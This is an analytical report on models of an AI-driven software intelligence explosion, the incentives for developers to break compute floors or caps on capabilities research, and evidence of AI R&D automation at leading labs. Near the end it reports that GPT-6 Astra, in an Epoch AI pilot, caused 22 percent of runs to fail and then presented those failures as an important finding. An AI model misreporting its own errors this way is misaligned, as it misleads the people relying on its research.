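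Davidson's last reply is that the formula assumes research is limited by its weakest part, when a developer may need just one route that works, such as improving the tools around a model or having the model generate better training data. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect such routes to run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Similarly, code that already runs at half the chips' maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. AI should help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model faster to run, and least with new model designs. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because of whatever AI can't improve.

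Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that an explosion happens despite the bottleneck. An explosion here means that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Differences in σ within this range seem to matter sooner than Davidson thinks. With a thousand times as much labor, research effort is already three times as high at σ = 1 as at 0.83, whereas Davidson expects little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

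### If better software makes experiments cheaper

With a fixed stock of chips, software improvements can still increase the number of experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. The growth equation can include this effect. Let κ measure how far software gains carry over to experiments:

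dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A^κ · K, A · L)^λ

K and L are now the starting amounts of experiment compute and AI labor, and A starts at 1. Each time software efficiency doubles, the compute an experiment needs stays the same if κ is 0, falls by about 30 percent if κ is 0.5, and halves if κ is 1.

When κ is 1, experiments and labor grow together. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion goes back to φ + λ > 1. Compute for experiments is then not a bottleneck, even if labor is useless without it.

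When κ is between 0 and 1 and σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments. Progress then explodes if κ times r is above 1, where r is the returns to research. The table gives the value r must exceed in each case, with computing power weighted at two thirds in the middle row.

| Elasticity | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | no value is enough | 2 | 1 |
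| σ = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| σ above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If κ is close to 1, σ hardly matters. So the dispute over whether labor can replace experiments may matter less than how quickly the computing power needed per experiment falls.

κ may not be 1, because most experiments involve training models, while automated researchers use compute mainly for inference, and the two kinds of efficiency needn't improve at the same rate. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, κ could even be 0. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the experiment and the full-size training run more efficient by the same factor, so a lab that uses the gain to build a more capable model can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

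A developer could avoid this shortage for a while by reducing the compute its model needs instead of making the model more capable. If it trained an equally capable model with half the compute, each near-frontier experiment would also need half as much. The developer could then run more AI researchers and more experiments, but the researchers wouldn't be any smarter. It could later use this much larger workforce to develop a better model, although it would then need large experiments again.

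### How far does the bottleneck reduce the returns?

At σ = 1, if experiments don't get cheaper, an explosion requires (1−γ) · r to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that a weight γ of two thirds on computing power therefore cuts the effective returns to a third of r. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI research, based on counts of published papers, run from 1.2 to 1.9 before the cut and from 0.4 to about 0.6 after it. Even the upper ends of the three 90 percent ranges, which Chan and colleagues list, fall to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.07.

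The weight on compute is uncertain. OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on salaries and research compute implies a compute share of 59 percent, and Ho and Whitfill's more detailed calculation gives about 75 percent. A budget share equals the weight in the formula only if the company spends its money where it is most effective. Otherwise, the share reflects where the company believed spending would be most effective, which is still somewhat informative.

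The cut also assumes that κ is 0. At κ = 0.5 the returns fall by only a third, and the central estimates range from 0.8 to about 1.3, so they again fall on both sides of the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden correct for the bottleneck much less, lowering r from 4 to 3. If they had cut r to a third at that step and kept their later adjustments in proportion, their median r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow in the typical run. This choice affects the result more than most others in their simulation.

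Other forecasts handle experiments in very different ways. Tadepalli deliberately leaves them out and finds a software explosion in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli estimates the returns from greater efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. A threefold cut would put that whole range below 1. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes σ is 1.

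At the opposite extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to software progress, an assumption that rules out a software explosion. In its model, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 on the simple trend. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

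To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose fairly steadily with training compute, as they predicted. But the smaller and larger models in a family use the same algorithms, so the comparison can't show whether labor or experiments produced those algorithms.

### Experiments that could settle it

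The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare how much each team improves its software. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but warn that it would be expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of the number of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they had twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

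The survey would work better with larger numbers. The effect of doubling the researchers differs by only about 3 percent between σ = 0.7 and σ = 1, and no manager can judge a difference that small. With a hundred times the labor, research effort rises 3.7-fold at σ = 0.7 and tenfold at σ = 1. Managers have never had that much labor, so their answers would be guesses, but a company could run the test with AI agents. It could give two teams the same budget for experiments and give one of them a hundred times as many agents. A third team, with a hundred times the smaller team's agents and budget, would show how much progress the extra labor could have produced without the bottleneck.

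An experiment like that would measure what today's agents can do with extra time, and better agents might do more. Mediocre researchers might run out of good ideas while many ways to save compute remained undiscovered.

Ho and Whitfill also want randomized compute budgets and tests of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. The latter tests are directly relevant to κ and to the argument about near-frontier experiments. A developer could pick the ideas that work best at several small sizes, predict how much each would help at full size, and then check the predictions with a full-size training run. Only the few companies that can afford such a run could do this.

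Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. With a few years of these figures, researchers could replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data and better estimate the weight on compute without running an experiment.

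## What does breaking the floor buy when computing power is scarce?

When experiments are the bottleneck, the payoff from breaking a floor depends on whether the floor takes labor or computing power.

### Taking back labor

Suppose again that a 20 percent floor diverts a fifth of a developer's research labor, but that progress now needs experiments too. Labor and experiment compute have equal weight in the growth equation, experiment compute stays at 1, and λ is 1. The floor lowers research effort from F(L) to F(0.8L). With σ at 0.7 and ten units of labor, effort falls from 2.41 to 2.26, a loss of about 0.15. (The developer starts with one unit of labor and one unit of effort.)

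The table gives the loss as labor grows. The figures in parentheses are days of progress lost per 30-day month.

| Research labor | σ = 0.7 | σ = 5/6 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 (3.2) | 0.107 (3.2) | 0.106 (3.2) |
| 10 | 0.146 (1.8) | 0.232 (2.5) | 0.334 (3.2) |
| 100 | 0.104 (0.8) | 0.375 (1.9) | 1.06 (3.2) |
| 1,000 | 0.051 (0.3) | 0.465 (1.3) | 3.34 (3.2) |

In the first row, the loss is about half the six days found in the labor-only calculation, because the floor doesn't apply to experiments. With a strong bottleneck (σ = 0.7), the loss peaks when the developer has about eight units of labor and then falls. If a developer with a thousand units broke the floor for a month, it would gain as much research as it used to do in a day and a half. With a weak bottleneck (σ = 1), it would gain more than three months' worth.

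Davidson's preferred range for σ starts at about 0.83, close to the middle column. There the loss keeps growing until labor has increased about 3,500-fold, so the bottleneck slows the rise in temptation long before reversing it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and zero, fall above and below the table's range. The loss with a thousand units of labor is about 65 when σ is 2.58, and a developer with far more labor than experiments loses nothing when σ is zero.

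The table doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find, which matters a lot if labor grows only because software gets better. Suppose each tenfold increase in labor requires a tenfold gain in software efficiency, and the returns to research are 1. At σ = 1, the capability gap from a month of defection then shrinks by a factor of about three with each tenfold increase in labor. It holds steady only if the returns are 2. The table is a better guide to the automation threshold, where labor can jump (900-fold in Davidson and Houlden's simulation) before software has improved much. With σ near 1, the temptation to defect could therefore rise sharply at the threshold and fade afterward.

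Labor counts for less in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model than in the table. The model assumes that a hundred times as much coding labor would only about double research effort. At that rate, diverting a fifth of the coders would lose about one day of research progress a month.

### Taking back chips

A floor on research compute takes from both AI labor and experiments, since they share the same chips. If a developer gives up a fifth of each, research effort falls by 20 percent whatever σ is, and the developer again loses six days a month. The table compares the research effort lost under the two kinds of floor when AI does all the labor.

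| Research labor | Labor floor, σ = 0.7 | Compute floor, σ = 0.7 | Labor floor, σ = 1 | Compute floor, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

In the bottom row at σ = 0.7, keeping the compute floor means giving up more than 17 times as much as keeping the labor floor. Scarce experiments still help the agreement somewhat, because research is slower at σ = 0.7 than at σ = 1, so six days of it are worth less. But the temptation to break a compute floor rises with automation in every case shown.

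Automation can even increase the number of days a developer gains by breaking the floor. As long as people do the research, a compute floor reduces only experiments, which delays the developer by about 3.2 days a month when both inputs are at 1. Once AI does the same work on the developer's own chips, the floor also reduces research labor, and the delay rises to six days a month.

A developer that divides its chips well gets as much progress from the last chip running agents as from the last chip running experiments, since otherwise it would move chips from one use to the other. The share of research effort lost to a small floor is therefore roughly the share of research compute that the floor takes. If agents use a tenth of that compute, a floor of a fifth of the agents takes 2 percent of the compute, and the developer loses a little over half a day of research a month. If agents use half,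 it loses about three days. Tadepalli leaves the division of chips between agents and experiments to future research, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share going to coding agents suggests that labor floors are slowing research by a growing amount.

The accounting rules determine how much of this a compute floor covers. Larsen and Dean count experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of AI for any of these as capabilities work, so a developer can't evade the floor by moving chips between them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that treats activities using little computing power as negligible. They would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than fail to count real capabilities research.

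Ignoring low-compute work is sensible if experiments are the bottleneck. But if labor is a good substitute for experiments, a few excellent researchers could matter a great deal even with very few chips. A developer could comply with a compute floor while assigning all of its best people to capabilities. This loophole should shrink as AI takes over researchers' work, because AI labor is counted as compute use.

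### A tenfold cut in research compute

In a simulation with the AI Futures Project's model, a company reaches a capability milestone and then loses 90 percent of the computing power it uses for experiments, AI researchers and final training. It divides the rest among them in the same proportions as before. Its progress is then about 6 times slower than if it had kept all its chips, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. In both cases, the company adds no chips or staff after the milestone.

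The calculation treats training as one continuous run that keeps adding to the company's effective training compute, E:

dE/dt = T · A

T is the computing power used for training, and A is software efficiency. The speed of progress, g, is the growth rate of E and equals T · A / E. When the company loses nine tenths of its chips, T falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the speed of progress immediately does too.

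It then partly recovers. The company keeps the model it has already trained, and its software continues to improve. The speed of progress changes according to

dg/dt = g · (growth rate of T · A − g)

Right after the cut, g is very low, so the term in parentheses is positive and progress speeds up. It keeps speeding up until E grows as fast as T · A. Because the hardware is now constant, T · A grows only as fast as software improves.

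Software improves more slowly when computing power is scarce, for two reasons. First, the company runs fewer experiments, and the model assumes a tenfold cut in experiment compute makes software research about 2.5 times slower. Second, the company needs better software to reach any given capability with less hardware, so it has used up more of the easy ideas by the time it gets there.

The arithmetic is simplest with φ at zero, where software that is twice as efficient is twice as hard to improve by a given percentage. The company settles at a fifth of its normal speed. At any given capability its software is twice as efficient as it would have been with all the chips, so improvements are twice as hard to find, and 2.5 × 2 is 5. In general, the slowdown N satisfies

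N^(2−φ) = 2.5 · 10^(1−φ)

If improvements never get harder (φ = 1), progress is only 2.5 times slower. The harder they get, the closer the slowdown comes to the full factor of ten. A sixfold slowdown corresponds to a φ of about −0.7.

The figure of 2.5 comes largely from a poll of AI researchers, who were estimating the effect of a cut far larger than companies normally make. With φ at zero, doubling the figure to 5 raises the slowdown only from 5 to about 7, so an error in it matters less than uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. If software is improving very fast with today's staff and chips, improvements are probably not getting harder very quickly, and the company would lose less from the cut.

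The continuous run is a simplification, but it handles sudden cuts better than a more common approach. Several models of AI progress, including *GATE*, multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. Cutting that total tenfold makes the company's best AI model worse overnight, as if the company had to retrain it with fewer chips. Leaving the total alone makes the cut look too mild, because every software improvement also upgrades training that the company finished years ago. The continuous run avoids both problems, but it probably understates the slowdown a little, since real companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

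The slowdown doesn't depend much on when the cut happens. With the median parameters, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels, and it is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding.

### A 20 percent floor and a 15 percent cap

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute means that the speed of progress varies with compute to the power of about 0.78. Gan's square-root rule uses a power of 0.5, and under it the defector in the opening example gained two and a half days a month. With a power of 0.78 the defector gains about four days, with a range of three to five across the simulation's 80 percent interval. The gain could be slightly over five days at first, because extra chips speed up training immediately and in proportion to their number.

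Spillovers from safety research slightly reduce this gain. The AI Futures Project assumes that a company spending 25 percent of its compute on published safety research gains as much capability as it would from spending another 5 percent on capabilities directly. Safety research would then produce a fifth of the capability gain that the same compute would produce if spent on capabilities, so breaking the floor would save about three days instead of four.

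The power also affects whether the chips for extra safety research should come from capabilities research or from customers. In Gan's model, a regulator wants to reduce risk with as little loss to customers as possible. If the power is below 0.31, cutting capabilities research delays progress so little that the chips should come from there, even if customers could use all the chips freed once capabilities research ends. If it is above 0.85, the loss from delay is so large that the chips should come from customers. The AI Futures Project's 0.78 and Gan's 0.5 both fall between these thresholds, so the answer depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

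A cap on capabilities research is far more tempting to break than a floor. Larsen and Dean propose limiting such research to 15 percent of a company's computing power. Their example company uses 66 percent, counting the customer use that feeds back into training, so the cap would cut its capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If Alder broke the cap while Birch kept to it, Alder would progress about three times as fast. In a month it would gain more than 60 days on Birch, compared with about four days from breaking the floor. Because the cap slows capabilities much more than the floor does, it is also much harder to sustain voluntarily.

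Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable agreement.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. According to Gan, Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's capabilities compute doubles that often, a cap that cuts it 4.4-fold always leaves the company with as much as it would have had about 13 months earlier without the cap. The company could use that compute at least as well as an uncapped company did, so it should never fall more than 13 months behind.

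The same reasoning limits what a developer can gain by breaking a floor. Cutting research compute by a fifth sets a developer back about 59 days if its compute doubles every six months. The lead from breaking the floor can't exceed that, however long the defection lasts. With fixed hardware, the lead had no limit and reached 72 days after a year. The limit makes little difference if auditors find the defection within a few months, but it would reassure a developer worried about a rival that cheats and is never caught.

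In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the delay caused by cutting capabilities research. The model follows a company for 18 months as its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, with compute doubling every six months. Halving the share of compute that goes to capabilities research delays the point where the AI outperforms top experts by 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Cutting the share by a fifth causes a delay of 39 days with growth and about 64 days without it.

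Whitfill and colleagues study a limiting case where experiment compute is the only input to software progress. After a transition of some months under the floor, software improves as fast as it would have without the floor, because its growth rate depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much compute the developer has. The developer still stays a fixed distance behind. In this case, a defector also gains nothing by taking back labor.

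All of this depends on developers continuing to get more chips. If a developer's compute doubles once a year instead of twice, the limit on its lag rises from 59 to about 118 days, and if compute stops growing, there is no limit. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it two years later causes a delay of about one year.

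A floor also adds most of its delay when extra time is less useful. The AI Futures Project notes that holding capabilities research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time at low capability levels, when the danger is smaller and AI systems are less useful for safety research. In the accelerating case of the earlier table of doubling times, a 20 percent floor adds three months to the first doubling of software efficiency but only about one month to the fourth. For a defector, by contrast, the days gained late in the process are worth the most.

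### A developer with more chips than its rivals

Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that its research might be about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. These figures imply that research speed scales with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.51, almost exactly Gan's square root. With the AI Futures Project's exponent of 0.78, the American company's research would be about 2.7 times as fast.

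The two estimates are closer than they seem, because Parrack's is about the speed of research, while the sixfold slowdown is about overall progress and includes the loss of training compute. Extending Parrack's figure to a tenfold difference in chips makes research about 3.3 times as fast, which is more than the 2.5 that the AI Futures Project took from its poll. Putting 3.3 into the formula above, with φ at zero, gives an overall slowdown of 5.7, close to the AI Futures Project's result.

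The next table applies both powers to a 20 percent compute floor between two developers, one with 3.5 times as many chips as the other. It gives the larger developer's speed as a multiple of the smaller one's.

| | Power of 0.51 | Power of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the floor | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Only the larger developer breaks it | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Only the smaller developer breaks it | 1.7 | 2.2 |

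The smaller developer remains much slower even if it cheats and the larger one doesn't. The larger developer therefore has little to fear from a secret defection, and can keep the floor without being sure that its rival does. It could divert up to 71 percent of its research compute and still match the smaller developer's speed. To stay one and a half times as fast, it could divert 37 percent if speed scales with compute to the power of 0.51, and 52 percent if the power is 0.78. A developer with a large advantage in compute can divert more of it when speed depends more heavily on compute.

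The earlier estimate was that American companies would lose up to six days of lead each month under a floor that covered only them. It assumed that Chinese developers could otherwise match their speed. By Parrack's figure, a company with 3.5 times as many chips as its rivals would still be 1.7 times as fast as them under the floor, so its lead could keep growing unless they copied its work.

The smaller developer has less reason to like the agreement. A floor that takes the same share from everyone preserves the larger developer's speed advantage, and the smaller one can't make up for that by cheating, so it might demand that the larger developer accept a higher floor. If the larger developer diverted 60 percent and the smaller one 20 percent, the larger would be only about 1.3 times as fast by Parrack's figure and 1.5 times by the AI Futures Project's.

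Developers with about the same number of chips have no such protection. If Alder and Birch are evenly matched, whichever one breaks the floor gains the full four days a month on the other.

### Agreements that let chips pile up

A shortage of computing power may not last as long as the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this problem in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while both countries kept building data centers. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

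The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. The 2040 figure is much less credible because it extrapolates the estimate across a 10,000-fold increase in chips and leaves out the time needed to train and test each new model. But even two weeks would give other countries very little time to respond.

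Forethought also points out that the buildup could allow an explosion that a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented. A developer might keep to the agreement at first because its AI researchers have too few chips for experiments, but have plenty a few years later. Under Plan A, companies would also publish their new algorithms, and a joint body could ban companies from using them. A defector could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

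A safety effort floor creates less of this problem because capabilities research continues throughout, so fewer unused ideas accumulate. A developer that abandons a 20 percent floor and all of its safety research also gains only 25 percent more compute for capabilities research, whether it owns a thousand chips or a million. A developer that broke a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute, abandoned safety research and stopped serving customers could increase its capabilities compute more than sixfold.

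Forethought leans toward halting the addition of chips and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. That would keep experiments scarce and reduce the speed a defector could reach, but Forethought is unsure whether it would be safer overall, partly because better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do. A freeze on chips has another drawback if the floor is measured in computing power, because a developer that kept to the floor could no longer count on new chips to limit a cheating rival's lead.

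## How far has AI research been automated at the leading developers?

A developer's place on the cost curve depends on how much of its research AI does and how much that speeds up progress. Companies seldom publish either number, but they do publish measures that are easier to collect, such as how much code their models write, how productive their staff feel and how well models do on set tasks. By those measures, AI has multiplied output by 4 to 50, but the best estimate of how much it has sped up Anthropic's overall progress is less than a factor of 2.

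### From code to research

Anthropic has released the most detail. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into production in May 2026, counting only lines it can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than a fifth. Claude's share was in the low single digits before early 2025. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by mid-2026, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

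Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that an eightfold increase in code multiplies each researcher's output by about 2.8, the square root of 8. The estimate uses a Cobb–Douglas model and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding.

The estimated rise in output per researcher hardly changes, staying between 2.75-fold and 3.07-fold, if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than that model assumes. If they substitute poorly, researchers cut back on coding once it becomes easy, so eight times the code implies a large speedup per hour (23-fold at an elasticity of 0.5) and many hours freed for other work. If they substitute well, researchers code nearly all day, and eight times the code implies only about a fourfold speedup per hour.

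Kwa settles on about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also uses more lines to do the same job, the figure could drop to around 2. By a very rough estimate, developers in an early 2025 METR trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

Some of the new code may also be worth little. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. If so, the company valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's time.

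Outside the AI companies, AI tools have increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40, 140 and 180 percent. According to MIT Sloan, developers with the tools started 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases than developers without them. Quartz (2026) reports that the study found 20 percent more releases and 741 percent more lines of code. That is more than eight times as much code, about the same multiple as at Anthropic.

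Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. (This is separate from σ, which concerns labor and experiment compute.) At that elasticity, with equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, unlimited AI effort could raise output by only 26 percent. But if people had spent half their time on work that AI took over, and moved all of that time to work that AI can't do, output could rise to about 2.5 times its original level. A research company can probably make that switch more easily than a scattered group of software developers. It also doesn't have to launch a product each time an experiment works, so the GitHub figures may be too pessimistic for AI research.

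### Staff estimates and trials

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. The estimate was for projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

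METR (2026) then published its own survey of 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies. The median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but not very important. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

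Trials are more reliable in principle, but AI has become so useful that they are hard to run. In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when METR let them use AI, even though they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Developers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result rules out zero effect. Both estimates of the speedup are probably too low, because some developers refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.

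METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI could be much larger, since the comparison group also had a capable model. But this was a pilot on one task with a clear numerical score, the kind where AI does best.

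### Research without a human partner

Anthropic tests each new model on a similar task, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect real training runs to speed up 52-fold. The results are still useful for comparing the models with each other and with a skilled person.

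AI agents have also done well on a more open problem. In the safety study where they closed 97 percent of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23 percent, the agents designed every experiment themselves. But they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working for a week put in perhaps 80. The result is therefore better evidence that a company can buy a lot of competent research labor cheaply than that one agent beats one researcher.

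Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

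If those rates hold generally, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers were on the wrong track in over two thirds of their decisions. Good researchers presumably do better than that. The model could still help a great deal as a second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

AI looks less capable in Epoch AI's tests on its own work. In the October 2026 round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded models on tasks such as planning a research project, using the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so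 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

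The headline result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Removing tasks once AI can do them leaves only the ones it still fails. Even so, an 82 percent score means a person still has to find and fix the remaining problems, which can take a large share of the time the AI saved.

### How much faster is progress?

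In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei can see unreleased models and internal data but was also arguing for a slowdown, so an outside check is valuable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a measurement of how far a leading developer has automated its AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times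 as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

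*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80 percent of the extra 0.9, added to 1). METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Amodei's view that AI's contribution rose sharply later.

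Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks with clear right answers.

Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. Kwa quotes the company as saying in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. In August it said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July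 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Progress has also sped up across the industry, at least in some areas. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

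The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents suggests heavy use but is weak evidence about results. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern still needs supervision, as the botched pilot experiment at Epoch AI illustrates.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates much smaller gains for the industry. It puts the speedup at 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress, because engineering is one part of research labor, labor is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. The essay's guess is that, unless Google DeepMind's staff mostly use Anthropic's models, the company gains much less than this because its own models are worse at coding and research.

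### The flat part of the curve

Amdahl's law links the speed of research labor to the share of work that AI has taken over, but METR's figure is for overall progress. Converting between labor speed and overall progress requires a rule for how strongly progress responds to labor. Kwa uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which overall progress doubles when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's comparison gave figures of 5, 8 and about 40.

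The figures in the table are calculated backward from an overall speedup of 1.7, assuming that each rule also holds for gains smaller than a doubling.

| Labor speedup needed to double progress | Labor speedup implied today | Share of work AI would have to take over completely |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 5 times | 3.4 times | 71% |
| 8 times | 4.9 times | 80% |
| 40 times | 17 times | 94% |

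The first row agrees well with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the code data. The last row is hard to believe, since Anthropic's staff claimed only a fourfold gain and even that was probably too high. If progress does respond so weakly to labor, AI probably caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

The first three rows are on the flat part of the curve. Anthropic's lower figure for August, 26 percent, excludes work that people direct closely and supports the same conclusion.

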